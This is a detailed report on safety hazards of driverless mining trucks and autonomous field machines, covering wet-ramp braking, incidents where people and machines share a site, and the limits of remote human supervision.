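On the same wet 10% ramp, with μ at 0.15, holding a steady speed uses 0.10 for braking and leaves about 0.11 for steering. Braking as hard as possible uses all 0.15 and leaves none for steering. If the wheels lock, turning them no longer steers the truck. That happened on a ramp in 2016, when a driverless truck braked for a water cart that was wetting the road, locked its wheels and hit the cart.

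In another slide in 2016, a truck left its lane on a freshly watered road, steered back and stayed in the lane for about 45 metres. It then left the lane again, which triggered a stop. It slid another 20 metres under heavy braking and ended up about 4 metres outside its planned lane.

According to the times in the 2017 report, the truck took about five seconds to slow from 47 to 9 km/h under medium braking, a deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared. Critical braking, the hardest kind, then took another four seconds to stop it, a deceleration of only about 0.6 metres per second squared. The road may have been wetter at that point, and the truck was already sliding sideways, so the figures do not prove that the harder braking was to blame. But they give some support to the view of Burgess-Limerick and colleagues that emergency braking during a slide may not have been the best response.

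Wolf imagines an off-road vehicle climbing a slope when its sensors pick up an obstacle that the terrain had hidden. The collision-avoidance system slows the vehicle, which loses traction, starts to slide and may roll over. Wolf suggests that it could be more reasonable to hit the obstacle and stop later on better ground, as expert drivers sometimes do.

This is plausible if the obstacle is a bush and unacceptable if it might be a person, so the vehicle would need to identify the obstacle. The simple rule is also more practical, because engineers can test whether a truck stops when it leaves its lane much more easily than whether it chose well between a crash and a slide. A sensible compromise might be to keep the hard stop for roads with good grip and use a gentler response on slippery ones, such as easing off the brakes until the wheels turn freely and then slowing in stages.

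If a truck cannot stop on the ramp, its safe state has to include a suitable place to stop. The MSHA handbook describes escape lanes and collision berms, which are long heaps of loose material that drag a truck to a halt when the driver straddles them. A driverless truck could use these only if they were on its map and someone had programmed it to steer to them, so its designers could not treat full braking as the response to every emergency.

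### Finding the wet patch before the truck does

Detecting wet roads is difficult, partly because mines have seldom measured slipperiness. People usually judged it by experience and "gut feel", according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Mine road safety* (2011), which reported on a pilot study of measuring it instead. A control system cannot take over this judgement without something to measure.

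In Tulloch and Stocker's method, someone drives a light vehicle with anti-lock brakes at about 35 km/h, brakes as hard as possible, and reads the friction from an accelerometer in the cabin. They test the road dry, then again after applying a measured 0.3 mm of water. Classifying one type of surface takes about five minutes. Tulloch and Stocker measured between 0.15 and 1.2 mm of water on roads at working mines, most often 0.3 to 0.6 mm, so a surface that passes the test may still become dangerous after an ordinary water cart wets it.

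A friction measurement also goes out of date the next time the cart passes. A truck could estimate friction continuously by comparing its wheel speed with its speed over the ground, but careful driving reveals little. Holding a steady speed down a 10% ramp shows only that μ is at least 0.10. According to the table, the truck might then need 21 metres to stop, or 126, or be unable to stop. To get a better estimate, it would have to brake harder on purpose, ideally before the ramp, but the surface there may differ from the ramp's.

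A cheaper option is to use the positions that water carts already broadcast to the control system. The system could mark a stretch of road as wet when a cart has just driven over it with its sprays on, and lower the speed limit until the road has had time to dry. This would have addressed the overwatered ramp in 2017, but it would also slow trucks on roads that were safe. It would not detect water from rain, a burst pipe or a cart whose transmitter has failed. It also could not measure how slippery the road was, because that depends on the material as well as the water.

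Farm machines can also fail to detect hazards. People who mow meadows know that a fawn may be lying still in tall grass, but LiDAR or radar on the front of a mower picks up mostly grass. The mower has to drive into vegetation, so it cannot stop for every solid return, which makes the detection threshold even harder to set than on a haul road. Dust adds to the difficulty because it can block a camera and produce false returns in a laser scan. Searching the field just before mowing helps, but it takes up some of the time the driverless mower was meant to save.

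### Slowing down or stopping for conditions outside the limits

If the site knows that conditions are bad, it can reduce speed. To keep the same stopping distance when friction falls from μ₁ to μ₂, the speed has to fall by a factor of

√[(μ₂ − *s*) / (μ₁ − *s*)]

If the friction coefficient drops from 0.40 to 0.15, keeping the same stopping distance means lowering a 40 km/h limit to about 24 km/h on level ground and about 16 km/h on a 10% downgrade. A single wet-weather limit for the whole mine is therefore a poor rule. At 24 km/h, a truck on the wet ramp would need about 45 metres to stop, more than twice the distance it needed at 40 km/h with good grip.

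A vehicle takes 90 seconds to drive a kilometre of ramp at 40 km/h and about 220 seconds at 16 km/h. A mine that always assumed the worst would run at the slower speed even on dry days, and Wolf argues that worst-case assumptions in general lead machines to underperform systematically. The mine therefore has a strong reason to use the wet limit only when it has to. Someone must decide when that is, and at Jimblebar nobody did so in time.

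An automatic trigger, such as a rain gauge that lowers the limits, would remove that delay. But a small storm can miss the gauge and soak the ramp, and the road can stay slippery for hours after heavy rain ends. In its comments on Jimblebar, the regulator said it was "critical that local conditions are verified", which controllers in Perth cannot do by themselves.

As the coefficient of friction falls toward the ramp's gradient, no speed is low enough to be safe, and the mine has to suspend work. Queensland's inspectors recommend this as one control, according to Mining Monthly's *Qld coal mine collisions reaching alarming levels*. Suspending work is expensive, and doing it badly creates new risks. If the control system braked every truck at once, those on the ramps might slide. A better procedure would stop trucks from entering the ramps, let those already there creep to level ground, and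 only then halt the fleet. A sudden storm may not leave enough time for this, so mines prone to such storms have reason to act on a forecast and accept some stoppages for rain that never comes.

The angle at which a tractor or forestry machine rolls over depends on how full its tank is, what its crane is holding and whether a wheel has dropped into a rut. A sensor can measure tilt accurately, but a fixed slope limit has to be low enough for the worst combination of these conditions. The limit therefore keeps the machine off some ground that an experienced operator would work without trouble.

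### Conditions nobody listed

Lists of hazards stay incomplete partly because conditions combine. Fifty listed conditions make 1,225 possible pairs, and few sites could plan for each one. In February 2019 a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine was reversing when it lost its radio link and stopped, as it should. When the link came back, the truck's LiDAR detected another truck parked behind it and it stayed still, but it then reversed into the parked truck. The company's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think something failed in the communication between the truck and the control room. Either way, a lost link and a parked truck are both ordinary events, and the collision resulted from the way one followed the other.

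Learned components have a similar problem because they depend on their training data. *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation* (Teng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes why open-pit mines are difficult for them. Blizzards, sandstorms and heavy rain disturb the sensors, and the edge of the road is hard to make out because the road and the banks consist of the same material. Rare, high-risk accidents hardly appear in the data, and the paper argues that models cannot learn to handle them from data alone.

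One response is novelty detection. Developers record what normal driving looks like to the sensors, and the software raises an alarm when the current scene differs too much from it. They don't need to list hazards in advance, but the software may raise alarms about new scenes that are harmless and miss dangers in familiar ones.

Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, make this argument and tested a different kind of alarm on a small wheeled robot. Their idea was to teach the alarm the moment at which a person first judges that carrying on is unsafe. Three people watched videos of drives in which a human had taken over, and each marked when continuing would lead into the hazard. The median of the three times became the label. The alarm learned from 163 such events and 329 minutes of normal driving at six sites. Every half second it estimates the chance that a dangerous stretch will begin within the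 next four seconds. It then adds up the evidence:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

Here *z*ₜ is how far the current estimate is above the site's normal level, and *k* is an allowance that *z*ₜ must exceed before it adds to *C*. A single odd image adds little, and its effect soon fades, but several suspicious images in a row push *C* over the alarm threshold.

Kang and Seo tested the alarm on 142 events at five sites that were new to it, and compared it with nine existing methods they had adapted to the task. They tuned every method to a target of ten false alarms an hour. Their alarm detected 85 events, and the best of the other methods detected 26. In 64 cases, their alarm gave more than two seconds' warning before the human took over.

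The three novelty methods caught between 21 and 26 events, mostly at one site where bushes and tree trunks visibly blocked the way. Elsewhere, the danger often came from side slopes that looked drivable. There, the new alarm caught 45 of 92 events, while no novelty method caught more than 11. Kang and Seo did not directly measure how often unfamiliar ground was dangerous, but the results fit their claim that unfamiliar ground and dangerous ground are not the same. The overgrown banks and side slopes in these tests are closer to forestry conditions than to those on a haul road.

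The experiment is encouraging, but a working machine would need much more. The alarm still missed 40% of the events, and the result depended heavily on how the training weighted them. When every event counted equally, detections fell from 85 to 45. Ten false alarms an hour may be tolerable for one robot, but a controller with 25 trucks would get 250 an hour, or one every 14 seconds. A truck at 40 km/h also covers 22 metres in two seconds, which is roughly the distance it needs to stop on a ramp with good grip and far less than it needs on a wet one. Because the labels come from people watching video, the alarm is unlikely to learn about hazards they cannot see in it, such as a thin film of water at night.

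An alarm also doesn't determine what the machine should do next. Dynamic risk assessment is meant to guide that choice by estimating the risk of each available action in the current situation, using information such as location, time, task and past experience. Wolf proposes it as an alternative to fixed worst-case rules but reports no experiment, and acknowledges that the result still depends on unreliable perception.

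An invented example shows how demanding this is. A truck on a wet ramp detects something in the road, and braking hard has a 20% chance of causing a slide. Someone has to decide how much worse it would be to hit a person than to slide, and this example assumes 1,000 times worse. If braking would save the person, carrying on is the better choice only when the chance that the object is a person is below 1 in 5,000 (0.2 divided by 1,000). Sensors on a muddy ramp in the rain are unlikely to justify that much confidence that the object is not a person.

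Measures that work without identifying the unexpected event may be more dependable. Low speed, wide spacing and keeping people away all reduce the harm from events that nobody predicted. When lightning struck a driverless truck in January 2018 and a tyre exploded, the mine kept people out of the area until it had established that it was safe to approach, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 260*. This precaution could protect people even if nobody had foreseen that particular accident. But although a mine can close off one damaged truck for a while, it cannot close a busy ramp every time a sensor picks up something odd.

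## What new hazards arise where people and driverless machines share a site?

Many people still work at a mine with driverless trucks. They drive the water carts and graders that keep the roads usable, load, refuel and repair the trucks, and recover those that have stopped. Sharing a site with haul trucks was dangerous long before automation. WorkSafe WA's *Traffic management on roads and other areas*, which draws on inspections and incidents from 2019 to 2022, describes collisions between heavy and light vehicles on haul roads, waste dumps and active mining areas, some fatal.

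Path reservation should reduce these collisions, and the companies' own figures suggest that it does. But it also creates a hazard that manned fleets did not have, because the truck's next move exists only in software, so people nearby have to look at a screen to learn it.

### The turning loop that nobody marked

On the night of 16 August 2014, a driverless truck collided with a water cart at Jimblebar. The controller had sent the truck into a turning loop that appeared in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground, and nobody had told other crews what the loop was for. The driver of the oncoming cart realised too late that the truck was about to turn across the road, and tried to get clear. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was significantly damaged. The trade site PACE Today suggested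 this might be the first serious collision involving an autonomous vehicle.

WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* lists the crossing paths, the unmarked loop, and the truck's speed and response time as direct causes. It adds that the mine's process for planning and assigning roads in the control system was inadequate. It also reports that the cart's driver was not fully aware of the truck's path, even though the cart had a screen for monitoring it.

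At night, at an intersection with no markings, the screen was the driver's only advance warning, so the point about the driver is not simply a finding of human error. Ordinary road habits may have made things worse. On public roads in Australia, a vehicle turning right gives way to oncoming traffic, but at driverless sites the manned vehicle gives way to the truck. The driver may therefore have expected the truck to give way, though this is only a guess and WorkSafe WA does not raise it.

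The mine's roads in the software no longer matched those on the ground. The software can also be wrong when the markings on the ground are correct. In May 2018, someone at a Western Australian pit changed the digital boundary of an autonomous drill rig so that it could move to another part of its drilling pattern. The new boundary was wrong, and the rig followed it past a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers noticed the rig behind a manned drill and called the control room, and it stopped about 15 metres away.

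### What a driver can read from a screen

Two drivers who meet at an intersection quickly pick up cues from each other. One may slow down or lift a hand, and if one is obviously looking the other way, a sensible driver waits. An empty cab gives no such cues. The truck's headlights show where it is going only once it has begun to turn. The truck also cannot detect that the person in the other vehicle has not noticed it.

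In principle the screen is better than a glance, because it can show the truck's assigned path before the truck reaches the intersection, and it works in the dark and around corners. But somebody has to look at it at the right moment and read it correctly, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report several incidents in which this did not happen.

In January 2015 the driver of a light vehicle saw a driverless truck's lights ahead and looked down at his screen to find its path. He couldn't see the path, so he zoomed out, then saw the truck's headlights turning towards him. The vehicles stopped 5 to 10 metres apart. Two vehicles approaching each other at 40 km/h each close the gap by 22 metres every second, so the gap shrinks a lot during even a short search of the map. A month earlier, another driver had been concentrating on a screen mounted between the front seats, outside the normal field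 of view, and came within about 4 metres of a truck at a Y-shaped intersection.

In June 2019, a water-cart driver was using the screen because a light tower shining at the windscreen made the intersection hard to see. The driver misread the truck's position on the map and stopped three metres from the truck.

Moving the screen into the driver's line of sight and making it zoom automatically would have helped in some of these cases. It would have helped less in 2016, when a sliding truck hit a water cart on a ramp. The water cart's driver had found the truck on the screen and judged that there was enough room to carry on, but a map of positions does not show how far a truck will travel after its wheels lock on a wet road.

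### Trusting the truck to stop

Over-trust means relying on a machine's safety features more than is justified. The clearest possible example is an incident in January 2018, when a light vehicle passed within 10 metres of a driverless truck. The truck's assigned path was on display, and it had slowed to turn right when the vehicle came from the opposite direction and drove straight through the intersection. The truck braked and stopped. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone could fail to notice a haul truck that close, and think it more likely that the driver counted on the truck to stop.

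They may be right, but they inferred the driver's state of mind from a replay of the truck's data. As in 2014, the truck was turning right across an oncoming vehicle that would have had priority on a public road, so a driver who had forgotten which rules applied might have done the same thing. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A give-way sign at the intersection would help a driver who forgot the rule, but one who was counting on the truck to brake would probably ignore it.

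Over-trust is hard to train away because the trust is usually justified. Each time a driver cuts in front of a driverless truck and it stops, the driver gets slightly more evidence that this is safe. But drivers can't learn what happens on a wet road from years on dry ones. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that over-trust combined with a loss of traction could plausibly kill someone.

Drivers of manned trucks informally discourage this behaviour by complaining on the radio when they have to brake hard. A driverless truck has nobody aboard to complain, but it records its stops. A mine could use these records to follow up every stop that a manned vehicle causes, including those nobody reports, and talk to the driver before the habit sets in.

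### Which mode is the truck in?

People can also drive most of these trucks by hand, so it matters whether the software or a person is in control. A mode error happens when someone acts as though the machine is in one mode when it is in another. In June 2014 a check driver calibrating a truck from the cab apparently switched it to manual by accident. The driver apparently believed that the software was steering, and fifteen seconds after the switch the truck mounted the bank of earth at the roadside. At 20 km/h, it would have travelled more than 80 metres in that time. Nobody was hurt, and the mine suspended the autonomous fleet.

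Remote workstations can produce the same kind of error. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a workstation for drill rigs that uses a wireless game controller whose buttons do different things depending on whether the rig is drilling, setting up or moving. They suggest indicating the mode with sound, so that the operator doesn't have to look away from the work to check it.

For people on foot, the dangerous confusion is between a truck that is out of service and one that is only waiting.

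### Stopped trucks that start again

The two trucks that drove off during their recovery in December 2019 had stopped after a communications trailer failed. According to WorkSafe WA's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021), the trucks had kept their radio link, but other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the control system was holding the trucks clear of the boundaries around those vehicles. People on site mistakenly believed that the trucks had lost their own link and could not resume.

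Deactivating those vehicles in the system therefore released the trucks, which resumed their previous command. Each sounded its horn twice and drove forward as two workers were about to board. One worker got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the truck drove past.

The trucks were safe to approach only in suspended mode. In exception mode, a truck can resume by itself. Lights on each truck showed which mode it was in, but the workers did not notice them, and WorkSafe WA suggests that earlier communication faults may have made them less alert to the danger. The trucks did not detect that someone was about to climb aboard.

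Apart from the trailer, everything worked as its designers intended. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues therefore argue that mines cannot find hazards like this by listing the ways components might fail. They recommend adding methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines when an ordinary command would be unsafe. For example, deactivating a vehicle is usually harmless, but it is unsafe when that vehicle's boundary is the only thing keeping a truck still and a person is standing next to the truck.

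A different hazard led to a collision in October 2018, when a worker was recovering a driverless truck that had stopped on a ramp. Other driverless trucks were passing it in a single lane. The worker started the truck and drove up the ramp before its equipment had begun to broadcast its position. Nothing in the cab indicated the delay, and the worker could not see another truck approaching from behind. That truck could not stop in time, and the two collided.

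On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Christmas Creek regained its radio link and reversed into a parked one. The cause is disputed. While Fortescue was still investigating, its chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said in a statement quoted by CIO that the collision was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect a Wi-Fi error.

Some of this disagreement is probably about what counts as the system. If it is only the truck's own sensors and software, Gaines had a point, since the LiDAR did detect the parked truck. But an autonomous haulage system also includes the radio network and the control system, and a truck that reverses into something it has already detected has failed in the way that matters most. Nobody has explained why the truck reversed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues take the sequence of events from a newspaper, so their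 diagnosis is tentative as well.

Fortescue also said that nobody was at risk. However, a recovery worker would sit in the cab of the parked truck, and a newspaper account in AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG* reports that the back corner of the moving truck hit that cab.

Loading areas are awkward for automation because the truck has to reverse close to a machine with a person in it. Mining Monthly reported that communications failed at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland while a driverless truck was in position near a manned excavator. The excavator's operator rested the bucket on the ground and left the cab. As the operator was returning, the link came back and the truck reversed into the excavator, damaging a hydraulic cylinder on its arm. The operator was not hurt. At Escondida in Chile, a union said that an autonomous truck had hit a shovel on 25 August 2025, though Reuters' *Escondida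 mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025) notes that this union often criticises BHP, which operates the mine.

In several of these cases the vehicle stopped safely, and the danger came when the reason for stopping went away. Designers of factory machinery usually make it stay stopped after a fault clears, until a person has checked that the area is clear and given a separate command to restart. The same rule would have prevented the near miss with haul trucks in 2019, provided that the person checking could see the trucks. But if a network dropout stopped 25 trucks, the controller would have to confirm 25 restarts without a view of the ground around most of them. Mines could limit the extra work by letting a truck resume by itself only if no person or manned vehicle has approached since it stopped. That would require reliable detection of people on foot, which the trucks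 in 2019 did not have.

### Which controls remove the hazard?

Safety engineers prefer controls that depend little on people's actions. They rank keeping people and machines apart first, automatic devices next, and procedures and warnings last. The main controls on a shared site compare as follows.

| Control | What it achieves when it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion zone | Removes the hazard, since there is nobody to hit | Someone checking that the zone is empty and that its barriers are intact |
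| Access permit | Limits who goes in, and when | Everyone following the entry process every time |
| Change management for digital roads | Keeps the software and the ground in agreement | Someone checking each change on the ground |
| Lights and horns on the truck | Indicate whether it may move | People noticing the signal and understanding it |
| Proximity alarm | Warns a driver | The driver hearing it and reacting |
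| Proximity detection with automatic braking | Stops the machine without anyone acting | Working equipment and enough room to stop |
| Recovery procedure | Makes the truck safe before anyone approaches | Workers recognising the mode, unless they can move the truck remotely |

Full separation is the most reliable control when a mine can manage it. The Bagdad copper mine in Arizona kept its last seven staffed trucks in a separate area while 33 autonomous ones worked elsewhere, according to Pitts in the trade site Skillings. But separating the two kinds of truck is easier than keeping people out of the autonomous area, because somebody still has to water and grade the roads that the driverless trucks use.

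On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into a manned excavator inside an exclusion zone at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. Two electronic boundaries surrounded the zone. The outer one raised an alarm if a suitably equipped vehicle crossed it, and the inner one stopped any bulldozer leaving the zone. Neither protected people who were meant to be inside, and the excavator was there all shift to clear the ground behind the bulldozers.

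Within the zone, safety depended on a ridge of earth and on people talking to each other. The ridge was missing behind one of the bulldozers' lanes. The excavator's operator thought all the bulldozers had moved to the other end during the meal break, and the crew's discussion afterwards did not cover where each one was working. The excavator did not appear on the control system because it had never had a unit for the bulldozers' system and a damaged sensor had disabled its other positioning equipment. The bulldozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways, then hit it several more times as the bulldozer kept driving towards its programmed coordinates. The bulldozer stopped after about 14 seconds because its tracks were slipping.

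NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) reports that the mine's risk assessment had identified collision avoidance as a possible control, but that the mine had judged it not reasonably practicable. The mine fitted it after the collision. A bulldozer now sets off an alert when it comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre and stops when it comes within 20 metres. Anyone who enters the zone carries a device that can stop every bulldozer within 400 metres. Manned machines must also stay at least two lanes from an active one. This is about 20 metres, since the zone had 30 lanes in 300 metres.

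With these controls in place, the mine no longer needs the earth ridges. This is probably an improvement, because the excavator's operator no longer has to know where every bulldozer is. But the mine now relies on positioning equipment instead of a physical barrier, and positioning equipment was out of action on the day of the collision. The control room now checks the system before work starts, but this is another procedure, and it would be safer still if the bulldozers could not run unless the excavator was transmitting its position. The new system also has a 30-second override for recovering a bulldozer that has stopped too close. This is useful, but WorkSafe WA listed people's ability to override critical safety functions among the causes of the 2019 near miss.

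Permits are weaker, because even the people who enforce them may not follow them. WorkSafe WA's *Haul truck collides with light vehicle in a designated controlled area* describes supervisors at a site with manned trucks who watched an empty truck pass through a single-lane area and assumed it was safe to go in. They skipped the entry process and collided with a loaded truck on their way out. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that vehicles with no awareness equipment have entered active zones at driverless sites without an escort. Such a vehicle does not appear on the map, so avoiding a collision depends on the truck's own sensors. A gate that opens only for vehicles with a working transmitter would reduce the reliance on permits.

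A mine could make its digital roads safer in much the same way. The control system could block the release of a new road until someone in the pit confirms that the signs are up and the crews know about it. That person could still confirm without looking, but the Jimblebar loop could not have been released unless someone had said there was a sign.

Drivers can easily miss warnings. WorkSafe WA (2025) describes a manned haul truck that collided with a grader after its proximity alarm had sounded for nine seconds. The driver had not heard the alarm over the noise of the radio and the two-way radio. A driverless truck has an advantage here because its detection system can apply the brakes directly. But detection can still fail. In October 2018 an autonomous drill rig drove into a parked light vehicle, and the mine stopped using the rest of its autonomous fleet while it tested the hazard detection.

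For recovering stranded trucks, WorkSafe WA tells mines to define the states in which people can approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also asks them to consider moving the truck by remote control or in a "follow me" mode. Remote recovery is better where the network allows it, because nobody has to climb aboard, but the network is often what has failed.

### Sharing the road instead of closing it

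NIOSH researchers Bissonette and Sbai, in *Evaluation of Models for Interaction Probability in Autonomous Monitor and Control Environments*, call the present arrangement "autonomous by isolation". They point out that exclusion zones, wide separated roads and access control make automation too expensive for smaller mines.

They propose that each machine should forecast where everything around it is likely to be over the next few seconds. For a truck that keeps to its lane, the forecast is a long, narrow area ahead of it. If the truck strays, the area widens sharply. Where two areas overlap, the software calculates

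risk = probability of contact × cost of contact

and compares the risk of carrying on with the risk of slowing down, turning or sounding a warning. The paper's worked example multiplies one in a million by 100,000 and gets 10, when the answer is 0.1. The slip does no harm in a proposal, but a truck that made it would overestimate the risk a hundredfold and stop for almost anything. Bissonette and Sbai had yet to test the idea, even in simulation.

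It seems too optimistic to expect driverless machines to be easier to manage at a mine than on public roads on the grounds that all the mine's equipment, people and even wildlife are known and no strangers appear. The excavator at Wilpinjong was known to belong to the mine, but the bulldozers' control system did not have its location.

### Why farms and forests are harder to close

A mine has a gate and a list of everyone who works there, and its operator can require training and a transmitter before letting anyone in. A farmer can require the same of employees, but not of a neighbour looking for a dog or a walker on a public footpath. In Finland, Norway and Sweden, the public has a right to walk through most forests. None of these people will be on the machine's map or know what its lights mean.

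Fencing is seldom practical. A square field of 100 hectares has a 4-kilometre perimeter, and a driverless tractor may work in several fields in a week. A logging crew may finish a site and move on before a fence would be worth building. Signs and tape can warn people where the work is, but people can miss or ignore them.

A tractor can make up for some of this by going slowly. At 8 km/h on firm, level ground, it brakes to a stop in less than a metre, plus the distance it travels while the software reacts. Stopping often is also less of a problem for a tractor than for a haul truck, because no other trucks are queued behind it. If the sensors detect something that might be a person, the tractor can wait until the farmer has checked.

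Driving slowly protects people much less around a harvester, because the tree it is cutting may be more dangerous than the machine. A 25-metre tree can kill someone standing 20 metres away, hidden from the sensors by other trunks and undergrowth. An operator in the cab can't see through them either, but may have noticed signs of people on the way in, such as a parked car or the sound of a dog. Without an operator, someone or something has to check the whole felling area before each cut.

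## Can a remote supervisor step in when the machine errs?

A remote supervisor can usually help a machine that has stopped and is waiting for a decision. Stopping a machine that is moving and doing the wrong thing is much harder, because the supervisor has to notice the error, understand it and get a stop command through before the machine reaches anyone. A safety plan that relies on "human oversight" therefore needs to specify what the human should do.

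### Three supervisory jobs

*Watching* means following a machine on screens while it works and pressing an emergency stop if it goes wrong. *Answering requests* means deciding what a machine should do after it has stopped itself and called for help. *Setting limits* means acting in advance, by drawing a boundary, lowering a speed limit or closing a road.

AEM, a trade association of equipment manufacturers, distinguishes in its guidance on autonomy between operators who monitor a machine and operators who respond to its requests. In one category, the machine works independently while an operator, on board or remote, monitors the surroundings and oversees the machine's decisions. In another, the machine monitors the surroundings itself and requests help from the operator when it meets an obstacle or a situation it can't handle.

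Watching is the least effective of a remote supervisor's jobs, and better screens would only partly fix this. When a machine detects a hazard, it can brake sooner than a person could tell it to. The supervisor therefore helps most when the machine misses a hazard, but then the machine raises no alarm.

When a bulldozer and an excavator collided at the Wilpinjong coal mine in 2019, a trainee operator under instruction was supervising three bulldozers, each with four cameras. Nobody intervened in the roughly 14 seconds before the bulldozer stopped by itself. A supervisor who looked at each of the 12 camera pictures in turn for two seconds would return to any given picture only every 24 seconds, so the whole collision could happen between two looks at the right one.

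In the 2018 case of the drill rig with the wrong digital boundary, the control room stopped the machine in time only because workers nearby saw it coming and called. People close to a machine can often watch it better than a supervisor in another city, which is a good reason to give them their own stop device.

### Fifty metres before the brakes act

Even when an alarm sounds, the supervisor may act too late. A truck at 30 km/h covers 8.3 metres every second. If the supervisor takes five seconds to understand the alarm and decide what to do, and another second passes while the command travels and the brakes respond, the truck will have gone 50 metres before it begins to slow.

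Adding this delay to the braking formula used for wet ramps gives the total distance

*D* = *vt* + *v*² / [2*g*(μ − *s*)]

where *t* is the delay and the other symbols are unchanged. The table compares a supervisor with an automatic system that takes an assumed one second to detect the hazard and apply the brakes.

| Road, at 30 km/h | Braking alone | Automatic system, 1 s delay | Supervisor, 6 s delay |
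|---|---|---|---|
| Level, μ = 0.40 | 9 m | 17 m | 59 m |
| 10% downgrade, μ = 0.40 | 12 m | 20 m | 62 m |
| 10% downgrade, μ = 0.15 | 71 m | 79 m | 121 m |

On the level road, the supervisor's delay accounts for 50 of the 59 metres, so stronger brakes would hardly help. On the wet ramp, braking alone takes 71 metres, and even an instant reaction might not be enough. Lowering the limit to 16 km/h before the truck reached the ramp would have helped more than any emergency stop, human or automatic, because the truck could then have braked to a stop in about 20 metres.

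Five seconds is an assumption, and probably too short. Car drivers who take over from automation can need at least 15 seconds before they watch the road as closely as in normal driving. A controller with 25 trucks must first find out which truck the alarm concerns, where it is and what is around it. At 30 km/h, a truck travels 125 metres in 15 seconds.

Slower machines leave more room, though not a great deal. A tractor at 8 km/h still covers about 13 metres in six seconds.

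### The ironies of automation

The best-known argument against relying on human monitors comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered automated factories and aircraft. She argued that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, yet they leave those same people the tasks they don't know how to automate and expect them to take over when the automation fails.

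One problem is attention. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She drew on vigilance research going back to Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, in which people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and missed more of them as time went on. An automatic alarm doesn't fully solve this, because someone still has to notice when the alarm has failed.

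People who rarely control a process by hand get worse at it, and they have to take over in unusual conditions, when they need the most skill. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. People get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, so those who supervise the most reliable systems may need the most training.

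Her argument shows that a designer cannot assume an alert, skilled person will be there just because the staffing plan includes one, though supervision may still be useful.

Marea de Koning's doctoral research in Finland on the safety of field machines also found that people who monitor complex automated systems for long periods become less alert, react more slowly and tire mentally, according to Tampere University's *Marea de Koning* (2025). Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024) adds boredom, confusion and automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever the machine proposes. It calls reliance on human intervention in autonomous machinery "impractical". That is fair for watching but too sweeping for the other two jobs, which don't require anyone to react within seconds.

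### What mine controllers actually do

The documented problem at mines is overload more than boredom. The controller who compared 25 driverless trucks with a fleet of 40 drivers also called the work "relentless". Controllers continue routine monitoring while networks fail, trucks slide and machines break down, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that the unpredictability of these events adds to the stress.

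They also cite a 2021 study by Chirgwin, who interviewed and observed controllers in several control rooms. Several who had worked with both manned and autonomous fleets had expected automation to make their jobs easier, but found it made them harder. Controllers often arrived before the production crews and stayed beyond the end of their 12-hour shifts. It was not uncommon for them to go up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and some went a whole shift. Often nobody was available to relieve them. When a controller did take a break, a colleague or supervisor might have to cover, so a person with 25 trucks could suddenly have 50.

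Six hours is twelve times Bainbridge's half-hour. The comparison is rough, because a busy controller isn't staring at an unchanging display, but no one could watch 25 trucks attentively for that long while also doing the rest of the job.

Some of the controllers' other work has little to do with the trucks. All the controllers Chirgwin interviewed had to write manual reports on their shifts, although the fleet systems already recorded large amounts of data. Requests arrive by radio, by telephone and in person, and a worker calling from the pit cannot tell when the controller is already dealing with someone else. Removing the manual reports looks like the easiest improvement, since it would free up time without changing the trucks.

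Interruptions may matter more for safety than the total amount of work. Building the digital roads takes sustained concentration, and routine requests for site access interrupt the people who do it, which can make them worse at setting limits. A mistake stays in the control system until somebody finds it, and every truck may follow it. There is no evidence that an interruption caused the wrong drill boundary or the unmarked loop at Jimblebar, but a mine could reduce the risk cheaply by having someone else handle access requests.

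Mining companies have had trouble finding and keeping controllers, which makes these problems harder to fix. Those who remain take on more work, and some burn out and leave. The shortage also makes it hard to release controllers for training. Moving control rooms from mines to distant cities may attract more applicants, but it takes controllers further from the roads and the people they depend on for information.

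These findings come from interviews and observation, which show that many controllers are overworked but do not measure how much longer an overworked controller takes to respond to a hazard, or how many accidents result.

### Leftover work and lost skill

The 25 mine workers interviewed for *From truck driver to systems engineer* described work much like the leftover tasks that Bainbridge predicted. They built virtual models of the mine, cleared objects that trucks had detected, and called trucks into the loading area. When trucks met situations they weren't designed for, workers had to adapt and find local workarounds. Most of this work is answering requests and setting limits, and there is little sign that anyone watches a truck in case it makes a mistake.

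Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, in a literature review for World Safety Journal (2022), consider driverless trucks only semi-automated because controllers and the operators of supporting machines have to help the trucks through situations that the designers did not provide for. One question in the review, which draws on 182 sources from 11 industries, is whether mines equip supervisors to improvise in these situations. Written procedures are of limited use here, because if someone could have foreseen a situation well enough to write a procedure for it, the designers would often have provided for it already.

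The evidence on lost skill is thinner. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues list loss of manual skills among the ways automation can fail, and the interviewed workers drove trucks much less while they gained computer skills. Neither source measured whether people had become worse drivers. They probably have, at least those who seldom drive now. This matters because a mine still needs someone to drive a stranded truck off a ramp.

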